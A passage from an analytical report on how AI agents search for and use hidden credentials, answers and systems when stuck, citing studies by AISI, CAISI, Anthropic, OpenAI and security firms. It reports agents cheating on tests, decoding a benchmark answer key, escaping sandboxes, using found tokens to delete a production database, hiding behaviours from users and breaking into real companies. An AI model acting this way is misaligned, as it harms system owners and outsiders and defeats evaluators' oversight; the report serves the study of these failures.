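Many agents kept going because they did not know that OpenAI had never switched on the check of how they got their flag. Most had worked out the correct flag from ExploitGym's public code, OpenAI explains, but they had read that the test included this check. They spent days looking for a way to satisfy it when they could have submitted the flag and stopped. An agent can therefore behave as if it were stuck when only its beliefs about the grader are stopping it.

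### What ordinary errors set off

OpenAI's research model and its security tasks were both unusual. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) tested mostly commercial models on much more ordinary work, such as summarising a file or fetching a dataset from a researcher's web page. Each agent ran in a container, a kind of sandbox, with software that could make the task go wrong by intercepting file operations and web requests and returning a false error. The rest of the internet still worked.

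The tasks used seven errors. Four occurred on the agent's own computer, where a file was missing, a script lacked a component it needed, or a file could be read only with extra permissions (two versions). The other three occurred on the web, where a page did not exist (a 404 error), a page lacked the requested details, or a site refused the request because there had been too many. Each task also had a control version without the error.

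Jha and colleagues define an accidental meltdown as "unsafe or harmful behavior in response to a benign environmental error", with nobody trying to manipulate the agent. They list 13 such behaviours, including searching unrelated folders, contacting strangers, bypassing access controls and making false claims about the result. A language model graded each run, and only behaviour of medium or high severity counted. Human experts checked 260 cases and agreed with the model's behaviour labels 96.5% of the time and with its severity ratings 89.2% of the time.

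Of the 2,000 runs with an error, 1,297 (65%) contained at least one meltdown behaviour. The agents left about half of these behaviours out of their final reports to the user. The errors seem to have caused the behaviours, since the grader found only one of medium severity and none of high severity in 406 successful control runs without an error. Errors also made runs two to three times as long, and runs with meltdowns were longer still.

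The absent file is the closest match to the protein case. When the file was absent, agents using OpenAI's GPT-5 went into local files outside the task's scope in 53 of 72 runs. The missing component and the incomplete web page together produced ten meltdown behaviours in 144 runs. Agents seem much more likely to look elsewhere when what they need could plausibly be there.

What an agent does when it gets stuck also depends on the program around the model. When GPT-5 met a 404 error, it probed the web beyond what the task called for in 83 of 120 runs under one agent program, 49 under another, 18 under a third and none under a fourth. Jha and colleagues also tried GPT-5 at four levels of thinking effort and saw meltdowns at every level, with no reduction at the higher ones.

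In one run, an agent lacked permission to read a local file. It searched the computer and found a log of commands that people had run with administrator rights, and learned from the log that it had those rights too. Instead of opening the file or asking the user first, it printed all the environment variables. The output included the secret value from the protected file, which the agent reported, and an unrelated key for the researchers' OpenAI account.

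Another agent was trying to fetch a dataset that did not exist. It worked out that the network was blocking the site, recorded its findings, and stopped. But the user had switched on a mode that tells the agent to continue until it reaches its goal, so it resumed. It got around the block in two ways and saved instructions for doing so in a memory file that later agents would read.

In a trial run, an agent got a 404 error on a researcher's website, guessed at other addresses, found the researcher's GitHub account, and read every text file in it. One file contained a well-known AI safety test that included requests for help making a biological weapon. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account the agent was using, and the incident eventually reached the university's administration and campus security.

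All 2,000 runs contained an error, so the 65% figure does not estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. The figure also depends on the mix of scenarios, and more than half of the GPT-5 runs with errors used the 404 scenario. Some of the behaviours also have little to do with searching. For example, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, made false or unsupported claims in 80 of its 120 GPT-5 runs with a 404 error. Jha and colleagues call their results a lower bound, which is reasonable for the variety of things agents might do but not for the rate.

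### Cheating on security tests

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured a narrower behaviour, unprompted cheating by AI models. AISI gives models capture-the-flag tasks, which are security exercises solved by retrieving a hidden flag from a simulated computer system. The models have to hack, but each task has rules about which systems and methods they may use. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly forbidden action to reach the goal by a shortcut that the task should not permit.

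AISI gives its results in a chart. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the five rates. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the same rates and reports 475 runs for each model. The Decoder also gives the number of runs for GPT-5.4, and the other numbers in this table follow from the rates.

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating, out of 475 | Rate |
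|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 67 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 60 | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 54 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 43 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 37 | 7.8% |

Altogether, the models tried to cheat in 261 of 2,375 runs, or 11%. An automated monitor counted these attempts, and AISI warns that it may have missed some, so the true rate may be higher. The smaller differences between models, such as the six-run gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, mean little.

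Models that got stuck commonly searched the internet for a published solution, attacked a system that was not the target (sometimes the one they were running on), or probed the test software in case it revealed the answer. They often tried several of these approaches. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet, while Anthropic's tended to bypass the sandbox's restrictions. Putting an answer key on an unlinked page would do little to stop a model from finding it through an internet search once any public document mentioned the page's address.

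When AISI asked the models about their cheating afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. They often said it was permitted, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

AISI found no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and attributes the differences mainly to how each developer trains its models. Jha and colleagues found that, among OpenAI's models, five of the 13 meltdown behaviours, including searches of local files and the web, became more common as the models became more capable. They caution that they had fewer runs for most models than for GPT-5. The results may both be right, since a more capable model can think of more places to look, while its training determines whether it respects a rule against looking there.

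A configuration mistake made one of AISI's tasks impossible. The model working on the task wrote a program and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against a less secure system.

### How much does being stuck explain?

The order of events in other experiments supports the idea that agents break rules because they are stuck. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gave coding agents tasks with a barrier that never lifted. Some agents guessed administrator passwords, tried to read protected credentials, or altered the tests to run a substitute for a locked file. Every one of these unsafe requests came after the agent had seen enough evidence to conclude that the task was blocked. When agents had no tool for reporting the problem, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash made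 unsafe requests in 18.0% of blocked runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 4.1%.

*ScopeBench* (2026) describes the same sequence in a task about a company helpdesk. The agent has an ordinary user's login and needs a code from a restricted ticket. It is allowed to try reading the ticket directly, but not to use an internal function that reassigns tickets. In one run, it turned to the internal function only after every permitted method had failed.

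Agents sometimes treat denied access as a fault to repair. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) reports that models facing a locked file wrote phrases such as "let me fix" and then ran commands to change its permissions. In another scenario, a model wrote that switching to a colleague's account might be risky, but switched anyway. The situation affected the scores more than the choice of model did. An access check protects a file from such agents only if they lack the rights to change the check.

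But some agents break rules when they are not stuck. AISI's *Incident Report* covers a separate set of 122 test runs in July 2026. In 10 of them, agents acted against real people or organisations on the internet. Mistakes in some task prompts had led agents to believe that no legitimate solution existed. In other runs, the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended but still overstepped. AISI therefore treats near-impossible tasks as one of several causes, along with persistence, open internet access and the lack of an explicit instruction to leave outsiders alone.

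Most agents that could have cheated either did not or were not caught. In AISI's cheating study, this was true of 89% of runs. In *Knowing When to Stop*, GPT-5.6 Sol stayed within bounds in about 96% of blocked runs, even without a way to report the problem. At a 4% rate, though, a company that relies on hiding and has 50 blocked runs a week should still expect about two out-of-bounds searches a week.

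The tests also make rule-breaking more likely than everyday work does, in at least two ways. First, developers and evaluators often remove safeguards to find out what a model can do. OpenAI's July agents ran without the filters and instructions that its products use, and with those instructions in place its agents attacked outside systems far less often. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters in the runs behind its incident report. Second, some tests leave the agent no good way to finish the task. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which imitates office work, the agent can fully meet its goal only by doing something forbidden, such as making a payment without approval. The people who could approve it are away until the task ends, so the agent can either stop short and report or break the rule. Real offices usually have someone to ask, though perhaps not when a scheduled agent runs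 overnight.

A diligent search is often what the user wants. Suppose the tea shop's stock figures are wrong because the warehouse has changed its password, and the owner asks an agent to fix them. The owner would want the agent to look for the new password in the settings, recent email and the stock script rather than give up after the first refusal. But the stock script also contains the hosting token, which would let the agent change anything in the shop's account. Once the agent has found the token, during a search the owner would have approved of, hiding it no longer protects the shop, which now depends on what the agent decides to do with it.

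## How well do agents find hidden things in tests?

In tests, agents that search for hidden things find most of those in ordinary places, such as configuration files, environment variables and version history. There is less evidence about unusual places. Some of it comes from experiments in which testers planted secrets, and the rest comes from records of agents that found answers they weren't meant to have.

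### Nine planted secrets

In late 2026, GitGuardian, which sells software for detecting leaked credentials, ran an experiment with ARTEX, an open-source agent system for penetration testing that takes its goal in plain language. Attackers use ARTEX too. In November 2026, TechRadar reported in *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* that researchers had found more than 1,400 copies exposed on the internet, at least a tenth of them alongside malicious tools.

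GitGuardian's researchers put nine fake secrets in an imitation GitHub repository, which holds a project's files and their version history. They placed the secrets in configuration files, the version history and side branches, which are parallel versions of the project. In some prompts they told the agent to look for exposed secrets, and in others they only asked it to assess the repository's security. This account comes from Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026), an article that GitGuardian sponsored and one of its employees wrote.

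Antipov (2026) describes one test in *ИИ больше не нужно учить взламывать. Он сам понимает, где искать пароли*, a Russian news article. Researchers tried five wordings of the request in 15 runs, using an agent controlled by one of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models. The agent searched for secrets in nine runs and found eight of the nine secrets each time. It started searching after 6 to 13 seconds. The secrets it found included credentials for Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, a database password, a GitHub token and a key for a language model. Even a general request to assess security led the agent to read configuration files and old versions.

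This version of ARTEX had no secret scanner, a program that recognises credentials by their format. It relied on general abilities such as running commands and reading text. GitGuardian has counted about 45 AI attack programs, including variants, and only four include a scanner the agent can use. If general abilities are enough, an agent that a company installs for harmless work probably has them too.

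The sample is small. An agent that succeeded only 72% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of nine successes in a row. Six runs never reached a search, so the agent found the eight secrets in 60% of all runs. The experiment also measured only whether the agent found the secrets, because restrictions in the Claude model kept it from trying out the credentials.

### Why a deleted key was still there

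One of the eight secrets was an Amazon cloud key that the testers had published in the code and then immediately deleted, as a programmer who noticed the mistake might. The agent recovered it from the history in Git, the program that most software projects use to record versions.

Git saves each version as a commit, which holds the state of the files and the identifier of the previous commit, its parent. A branch is a name that points to the newest commit in a line of work. Suppose commit A adds a script containing a key, commit B removes the key, and the branch "main" points to B. The current files no longer contain the key, but A still does, and B links back to A. The command "git log" starts at B and follows the parent links back. With one option, it prints every line that changed along the way, so the key appears as a deleted line. With another, it starts from every branch, not only "main".

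The secret that the agent missed was in a detached commit, one that no branch leads to. A commit can become detached when a programmer rewrites the history instead of adding to it. In the example, the programmer would replace A with a new commit that never had the key, and move "main" to it. Git may keep storing A for some time, but "git log" no longer reaches it from any branch. Anyone who knows A's identifier, normally 40 hexadecimal digits, can still open it. The command "git fsck" can list leftover commits without their identifiers on a computer that still stores them, but an ordinary fresh copy of the repository leaves them out.

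All nine runs missed this same secret. If each run had missed one of the nine secrets at random, the chance of all of them missing the same one would be about 1 in 43 million. The runs were therefore far from independent, and a hundred more might well have missed it too. But a different model, or a prompt that mentions detached commits, could lead an agent to the right command, so the owner can't rely on the secret staying hidden.

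If the tea shop keeps its stock script in Git, deleting the hosting token from the script leaves a copy in the history. GitGuardian's agent searched Git history without being prompted to. The owner has to cancel the token with the hosting company to make every copy useless.

### Who chose the hiding places

The agent's score of eight out of nine depends on where GitGuardian put the secrets. If the researchers had put four of the nine in detached commits, the same agent might have found only five. GitGuardian's own guide to comparing scanners, *Secrets Detection Vendors* (2026), warns that the choice of data alone can reverse a result. The company also earns money when people worry about leaked credentials, so it has an interest in publishing experiments where an agent finds them quickly.

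Real credentials are often easier to find than some of the planted ones. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) describes a scan of 224 million public repositories. The scan covered only the mid-2025 version of each project's main branch, without its history, so an agent could have found the same credentials without reading old versions. When the company tested the credentials in July 2026, 543,699 still worked, and half had been public for more than two years. The scan doesn't show how many more credentials are in version histories, and Truffle Security has a commercial interest in the findings because it sells scanning software.

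A second company, Tracebit, tested ARTEX in Amazon's cloud. *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* (November 2026) reports that the agent touched at least one decoy in each of 59 runs, usually within five minutes. A decoy is a planted file, address or credential with no legitimate use, so any use of it raises an alarm. The sample is larger than GitGuardian's, and the result points the same way. But Tracebit sells decoys, and people place decoys where they expect an intruder to look. The test is good evidence that agents reach obvious places fast, but little evidence about whether they find a credential whose owner tried hard to hide it.

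### Answers to other tasks

Agents have also found things that the testers did not know were reachable. ProjectDiscovery, a security tools company, regularly runs new models on its own capture-the-flag tasks. One of its researchers reports in *Oh My Rogue Agent*, a July 2026 post, that about 20% of the solutions used a different vulnerability from the one the task was built around. Four of the cases in the post involve searching.

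The first agent ran on Qwen3.6-27B, which the researcher estimates is 30 to 50 times smaller than the leading models. Its task was to break into an application without seeing the source code. When it got stuck, it looked for the source code anyway, listing the files and environment variables in its sandbox. One variable contained the address of a machine on the internal network. The agent found an open port on that machine and reached the service where ProjectDiscovery recorded what happened in every task. After working out how to query the records, it found solutions to all the other tasks in the run and submitted a flag from those records. It doubted that this was the right flag and kept trying to break into the application.

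DeepSeek V4 Pro got stuck in a similar way and searched the whole filesystem with the "find" command. It found a secret file that ProjectDiscovery had deliberately made available for configuration. The agent identified the type of service the secret belonged to, contacted that service, and logged in with the default password. It then used the service to reach the container where the task was running and took the flag directly from there.

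In the third case, the agent had to trick a server into sending requests to its own internal network, where the flag was. ProjectDiscovery was running many tasks at once and had tried to keep their networks apart. In three runs, the agent looked up the names of nearby machines, found one from a different task, broke into it, and submitted that task's flag. These runs were scored as ordinary failures, and the company noticed what had happened only because it reviewed a task that kept showing up as unsolved.

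In the fourth case, the agents needed no internal network because ProjectDiscovery had left web search on. An agent using the model Kimi K3 recognised its target as a publicly available practice application and found the original source code online, with the flag written in it. ProjectDiscovery had altered the task, so the agent then made its own copy of the application, studied how it worked, broke in and extracted the flag. Versions of Grok and DeepSeek did much the same.

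ProjectDiscovery reports that these detours almost always began with environment variables, the filesystem or the local network. Those places are easy to search, so starting there fits the *q*/*c* rule. The agents also did not need large budgets. ProjectDiscovery normally stops a run after 60 model calls and spends $10 to $20 on it, though it sometimes lets a promising run continue.

Agents asked for a security assessment of a website usually stayed on that website at first, while agents told to "go hack this" looked up who had registered the address and which other machines belonged to it. When agents left the website, it was mostly to look for source code, and they rarely left once ProjectDiscovery told them they had no access to it.

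The researcher chose these cases because they were interesting, and doesn't say how many searches failed. Some clearly did, since agents looked many times for a version control system on the company's network and never found one, because the company gives its agents no access to one. The 20% figure doesn't measure how often searches succeed either, since an agent can solve a task through an unplanned vulnerability without finding anything hidden.

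Forbidding an agent to look in particular places can leave others open. Endor Labs' *Recall, not reasoning* describes a test of coding agents whose instructions barred them from looking up an existing fix in the version history or on the web. One task involved Mako, a library for building web pages. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, found a folder where a testing tool had installed a finished copy of the library. It loaded the copy, printed its location, and read out the complete function it was supposed to write.

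### An answer key with its key attached

ProjectDiscovery's runs were short, but Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 show what an agent may try when it can run for much longer. Anthropic used BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions from OpenAI whose answers are on the web but hard to find. Agents need the open web to take this test, so OpenAI published the questions and answers in scrambled form to keep agents from finding a readable answer key.

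*Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how an AI agent came to suspect that it was taking a test. Anthropic gave the BrowseComp questions to a group of agents, one of which could send others to search. The company found 11 answers that came from benchmark materials instead of real research. Nine had an ordinary cause, such as a paper or blog post that printed a question with its answer. In the other two runs, the model worked out which test it was taking and decoded the answer key.

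These two runs began with normal searches. In one, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*, the model went through about 30 million tokens (the words and word pieces that models read and write) across dozens of sites and twelve languages. After hundreds of failures, it considered that such an oddly specific question might come from a test, and it added phrases like "trivia question" and "AI benchmark question" to its searches. It compared its question with 122 of the 165 public questions in GAIA, another test for agents, and found no match. Then it worked through the other benchmarks it knew by name, including BrowseComp, and sent agents to find out how to decode the answers.

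OpenAI's code for scrambling the answers was public. It turns a password into a string of bits, repeats that string until it is as long as the text, and combines the two with XOR, an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. Applying XOR again with the same string restores the text. The model found the code and the password and wrote a short program to decode the answers. Its web tool couldn't process the official file, so it found another copy on Hugging Face and decoded all 1,266 answers. In one run, it checked the decoded answer with an ordinary search before submitting it, and in the other it submitted the answer straight away.

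Many headlines described this as cracking encryption. flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Says AI Cracked Encryption! The Key Was in the Lock*, a post on a security blog, objects that the password was in the same public file as the scrambled answers. Each row held a question, an answer and a "canary", a marker string meant to show whether a model had been trained on the file. The canary was also the password. The post calls the scheme obfuscation and accuses Anthropic of misleading readers by not saying where the password was.

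The objection is right about the cryptography, because the key is stored beside the scrambled answers and a programmer who had the file could decode them in minutes. The hard part was recognising the test and finding the file, and scrambling the answers would not have prevented either. OpenAI's scheme does keep readable answers out of ordinary search results, so it works against a searcher who isn't looking for an answer key.

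In 16 other runs, the model tried the same strategy and failed. Login requirements stopped six attempts, and unsuitable file types stopped three more. Only the login requirement checks who is asking, although flyingpenguin counts both as real access controls. An unsuitable file type is just an inconvenience, which one successful run got past by finding a different copy. In four runs, the search for the benchmark displaced work on the original question, and the model never gave a usable answer.

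The model tried the decoding in 18 of 1,266 runs (1.4%) and succeeded in 2 (0.16%). The more widely quoted rates, 0.87% for groups of agents and 0.24% for single agents, cover unintended solutions of every kind. They correspond to the 11 and 3 such solutions that Anthropic lists in corrections to its report on the model. The groups' rate is 3.7 times as high, perhaps because several agents can follow more leads than one, but with counts this small the difference could also be luck. If both setups were equally prone to unintended solutions, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would occur about 6% of the time.

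When Anthropic blocked the leaked pages and reran the 11 questions, the model still answered eight correctly, so it hadn't needed the leak for most of them. The groups' overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

The search could use a lot of tokens. One run used about 40.5 million, 38 times the median, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Breaks BrowseComp Benchmark by Deductive Reasoning* (2026). A limit of ten times the median would have ended that run about a quarter of the way through. Anthropic did not treat the behaviour as a security problem because it had not restricted the search, but it acknowledged that the case raises concerns about how far a model might go to finish a task.

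Agents can also leave new material for others to find when they search. During these tests, Anthropic noticed that some online shops automatically create a permanent page for whatever a visitor searches for, even if they don't sell it. When an agent types a detailed question into such a shop's search box, the question becomes the title of a public page, which a later agent with the same question may find.

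### Secret designs

Finding a hidden design is different from finding a hidden file, because the searcher has to work out how something behaves. Memory chips are one way to test whether agents can do that. A chip stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Rapidly activating one row many times can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. In a Rowhammer attack, a program does this deliberately. It uses only memory it is allowed to use, but the flipped bits may belong to another program or the operating system, and flipping the right one can give the attacker more control over the computer.

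A typical defence tracks which rows a program activates often and refreshes their neighbours, restoring the charge before any bits flip. An attacker who knows how many rows the defence can track might try to hammer more than that. Manufacturers reveal little about the defences inside their chips, as Loughlin, Saroiu and colleagues complained in *Stop! Hammer time*, but researchers have broken them anyway.

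In *AI Agents Can Defeat Security by Obscurity for Rowhammer Defenses* (2026), Saroiu, Wolman and colleagues at Microsoft tested how well this secrecy protects against agents. They took seven underprovisioned defences, meaning ones with too few resources to provide full protection, and set up three levels of disclosure: white-box, where the attacker knows the design; grey-box, where the attacker knows part of it; and black-box, where the attacker can only try things and watch what happens.

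The agents had to find sequences of memory accesses that flipped bits, triggered an extra kind of refresh called DRFM as often as possible, or made the memory controller, the circuit that manages access to memory, wait as long as possible. The last two can slow a computer down without changing any data. The agents succeeded however much information the researchers withheld. Saroiu and colleagues conclude that "design secrecy should not be counted as a defense layer."

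The study's conclusion goes further than its result supports. Agents can succeed at all three levels and still need more attempts, time or money when they know less, which would matter to an attacker with a small budget. The defences were also weak from the start, so in each case there was an attack to find. The study is good evidence that secrecy won't protect a weak design from a persistent agent, but it doesn't show whether agents can break a sound one.

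People can also break secret memory defences. In *Phoenix*, Meyer, Jattke and colleagues (2026) worked out for the first time how the hidden defences in DDR5, a recent generation of memory, operate. DDR5 was harder to attack than the previous generation because the attack had to precisely track thousands of refreshes. Kaspersky's summary, also titled *Phoenix*, reports that the researchers urged manufacturers to stop relying on security through obscurity. A few specialists could already get past secret defences, and agents may let people with less expertise do the same.

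The results are more mixed for obfuscated software, which developers have rewritten to be hard to understand but still work. In early 2026, a customer told Quarkslab, a security company, that AI had made obfuscation pointless, and showed that a model had recovered hidden strings from one of the customer's programs. Quarkslab then asked agents to recover strings from a series of increasingly hardened programs. In *Defeating AI-assisted reverse engineering, or at least trying to*, Quarkslab judges the customer "not right, but not entirely wrong either". The experiment went wrong in three ways, so it can't settle whether AI has made obfuscation pointless.

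### How often agents find the answers

Counts from large collections of ordinary test runs are a better guide to how often agents find hidden answers than striking cases are. In 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its past transcripts for cheating. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the testers built it, in a way that invalidates the measurement.

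CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it used AI models to review them. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains that three models read each transcript along with a list of known tricks for that test and information about the intended solution. Each model gave its suspicions a confidence score from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted those that averaged 5 or more. People then checked every case of successful cheating. This removes false alarms but doesn't find cases the models missed, so the resulting rates are lower bounds.

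Agents rarely find hidden answers in tests. On Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from past competitions, agents found the flag or a walkthrough online and used it to solve the task in four runs, or about 0.3%. Three of the runs used GPT-5 and one used o3, an earlier OpenAI model. In one run, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough and searched it for "HTB", the letters that marked a flag in that competition. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix old bugs in real software, o3 looked up a newer version of the code that already contained the fix in two of about 2,500 runs. Claude Opus 4 sometimes read later commits in the version history, but never the one with the official fix.

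CAISI also accidentally left a Cybench solution in a configuration file, where agents found it.

These rates are far below the 11% of runs in which AISI detected attempted cheating. The figures are hard to compare because AISI's covers newer models and counts attempts, while CAISI's count successes. The highest rate in CAISI's review, 4.8% on a different set of security tasks, came from agents that crashed a server instead of using the intended vulnerability, not from agents that found something hidden.

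CAISI found many more attempts than successes. Some agents edited a local copy of a program to remove its protections, which had no effect on the real target. On Cybench, all 14 models in one comparison tried at least once to guess a flag by combining words and clues from the task description. Some did so in most of their attempts, but none of the guesses was right.

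## What happened when agents found real credentials and systems?

During 2026, agents found exposed credentials and unguarded services that belonged to real companies. Some agents were doing ordinary work, some were taking tests that turned out to have a way onto the open internet, and some were working for attackers. In a few cases, the resource had no access check. More often, the agent passed the check with a valid credential that somebody had left in a readable place.

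### A token in an unrelated file

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system where programmers try out changes before customers see them. The company's founder, Crane, wrote the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent came across a credential that didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database.

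PocketOS rents its servers from Railway, a hosting company, and the agent needed a Railway token to delete anything there. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove domain names, but Railway also accepted it for deleting volumes. The agent sent a single deletion request without asking anyone, although its instructions forbade destructive commands that the user hadn't asked for. Nine seconds later, the production database that customers rely on had been deleted.

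The tea shop's stock script has the same weakness. Crane doesn't say how many files the agent opened before it found the token, so the case doesn't show how well the token was hidden.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour, but this one fits the other facts, because the agent was trying to repair the staging copy.

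The volume also held its backups, so the request deleted those too, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild reservations from card payments, calendars and confirmation emails. According to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, the disruption lasted 30 hours, and both companies say the data has since been recovered.

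PocketOS and Railway disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane writes that Railway offers no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource, so every token is in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, answers that a token can cover a whole account, one workspace, or one project, down to a single environment. PocketOS's token covered the account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work needed.

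A token limited to staging would have prevented this deletion. But the three token types limit only where a token works, not what it can do there, and a token that manages a live service's domain names has to work in production. Railway has a fourth method with finer permissions, but it is meant for other companies' apps. Crane's complaint therefore seems valid where it concerns limits by operation.

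Railway gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but only if they had deleted it through the website. When a program sent the same command through the API, the interface for other programs, Railway deleted the volume immediately. Railway added the delay to the API after the incident. As with forced browsing, the designers had protected the route they expected people to use instead of the resource itself.

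### Five minutes from search to theft

The PocketOS agent was working for the token's owner, but attackers also send agents to look for other people's credentials. On 5 November, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) described intruders who used ARTEX, the agent system that GitGuardian and Tracebit tested, to search GitHub for application secrets, which are passwords that programs use to log in. Anyone who has a program's secret can do whatever that program is allowed to do inside its tenant, which is one organisation's part of Microsoft's cloud.

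Help Net Security retells one case in which an agent searched public code on GitHub, found a secret and signed in as the program the secret belonged to. Five minutes after the search began, it started copying data from a key vault, a service for storing passwords and keys. A batch of its requests to the vault failed because they used the wrong version of the interface. The agent corrected them within about 28 seconds, without human help.

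Secret scanners have searched public code for years, but they only report the credentials they find. This agent also logged in, read an error message about a wrong version number and corrected its request. An attacker could have scripted the search and the login, but the script would have stopped at the error unless its author had planned for it.

The five minutes began when the search started, not when somebody published the secret. A secret that had been on GitHub for three years would give the same figure. The case is therefore little evidence of how quickly an owner has to react to a new leak, although that is the subject of the article's headline. Truffle Security found that many owners don't react for years. Five minutes may also be unusually fast. The FBI warned a few days later that some ARTEX intrusions took under three hours from first targeting an organisation to gaining privileged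 access.

The theft was part of a larger campaign. *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) reports that Microsoft saw a single internet address signing in to various organisations' tenants from 28 October, using stolen application credentials that still worked. In one case, the intruders took data from key vaults and storage accounts and misused the victim's AI services. Later in November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups that have abused the tool, including Salt Typhoon. It says ARTEX speeds up work these groups already did, such as mapping networks and attacking credentials.

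The credential that opened the key vault was in public code, and Microsoft's login service accepted it because it was valid. A key vault is still a sensible place to keep passwords. The owner could have kept the intruders out by cancelling the credential in time, or by denying the program access to the vault if it didn't need any.

### Four tests that reached real companies

After OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, the model broke into real systems, affecting three organisations. Anthropic's later assessment adds a seventh run, from January, that the first review missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found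 nothing else as serious.

Six in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500. The rate would be higher among runs in which the agent was stuck and had a working connection, which are the runs that matter most here.

All seven runs used capture-the-flag tasks from Irregular, an outside company that builds security tests. The prompts told the model that it had no internet access and didn't specify which systems were off limits. But a misunderstanding between the two companies had left internet access open. The models got into real systems through common weaknesses. Sophos, a security company, lists weak passwords, reused credentials, endpoints that required no login and an exposed debug page, and notes that none of them was new.

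In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a particular user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without success. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the company and found a real business with a nearly identical name and a live web application. About 45 actions later, it had downloaded every user's email address. It went on to read user data, find stored secrets, delete a user's account and copy chat histories. The model had recognised that the site was real, but assumed that the site was part of the exercise because it was reachable.

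Other intruders had already accessed the system. The model found user accounts with names like "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had created.

In another incident, an unreleased research model lost its target because the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. The model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It then scanned roughly 9,000 targets, including addresses near its old target's, and found a company's application with an open debug page. Debug pages show programmers the internal state of a running program, and this one displayed credentials. Using these credentials and other well-known techniques, the model got into the company's systems, downloaded files and installed a remote-control script.

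Nobody had directed the model to this company. Like someone guessing short links, the model needed only one correct guess in thousands of tries, so it could find the debug page even though the owner might reasonably have thought that no one would look for one at that address.

The model stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. Anthropic replayed the run many times from that point, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. The company seems to have been lucky that the attack ended when it did.

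In the January run, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 cut off its own target by giving it a network address that another machine was already using. The model tried to abandon the task, but the command for giving up failed then and on seven later attempts. It kept exploring and reached an outside party's machine, where a password in a file gave it administrator access. It collected more credentials, changed settings to make the machine easier to enter, and read one person's private information before its budget ran out.

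Claude Mythos 5 took a more roundabout route, starting with credentials it found inside the exercise that also gave it internet access. It then read a document telling a fictional company's staff to install a Python package (ready-made code) whose name nobody had registered. The model uploaded a malicious package with that name to PyPI, the public site from which most people install Python code, and waited for the fictional staff to install it.

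The package stayed on PyPI for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. One company's scanner exposed its credentials to the package, and the model used them to access the company's live database. Code that such a scanner runs may be able to read whatever the scanner can read, so the scanner is a poor place to keep credentials for important systems.

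Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the intrusion. So the owner of an open endpoint or a weak password can't conclude much from having noticed nothing so far.

In July, Anthropic attributed the attacks mainly to the models' false belief that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. It now thinks its claims about what the models believed were too strong. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the run's actions one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said so for 1% of them. In replays, the model gave up its original plan to upload the package only when the text in front of it explicitly stated that the site was on the public internet. Owners of real systems therefore can't rely on an agent to notice that it has left the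 test.

### What exposed tokens and unknown flaws each gave OpenAI's agents

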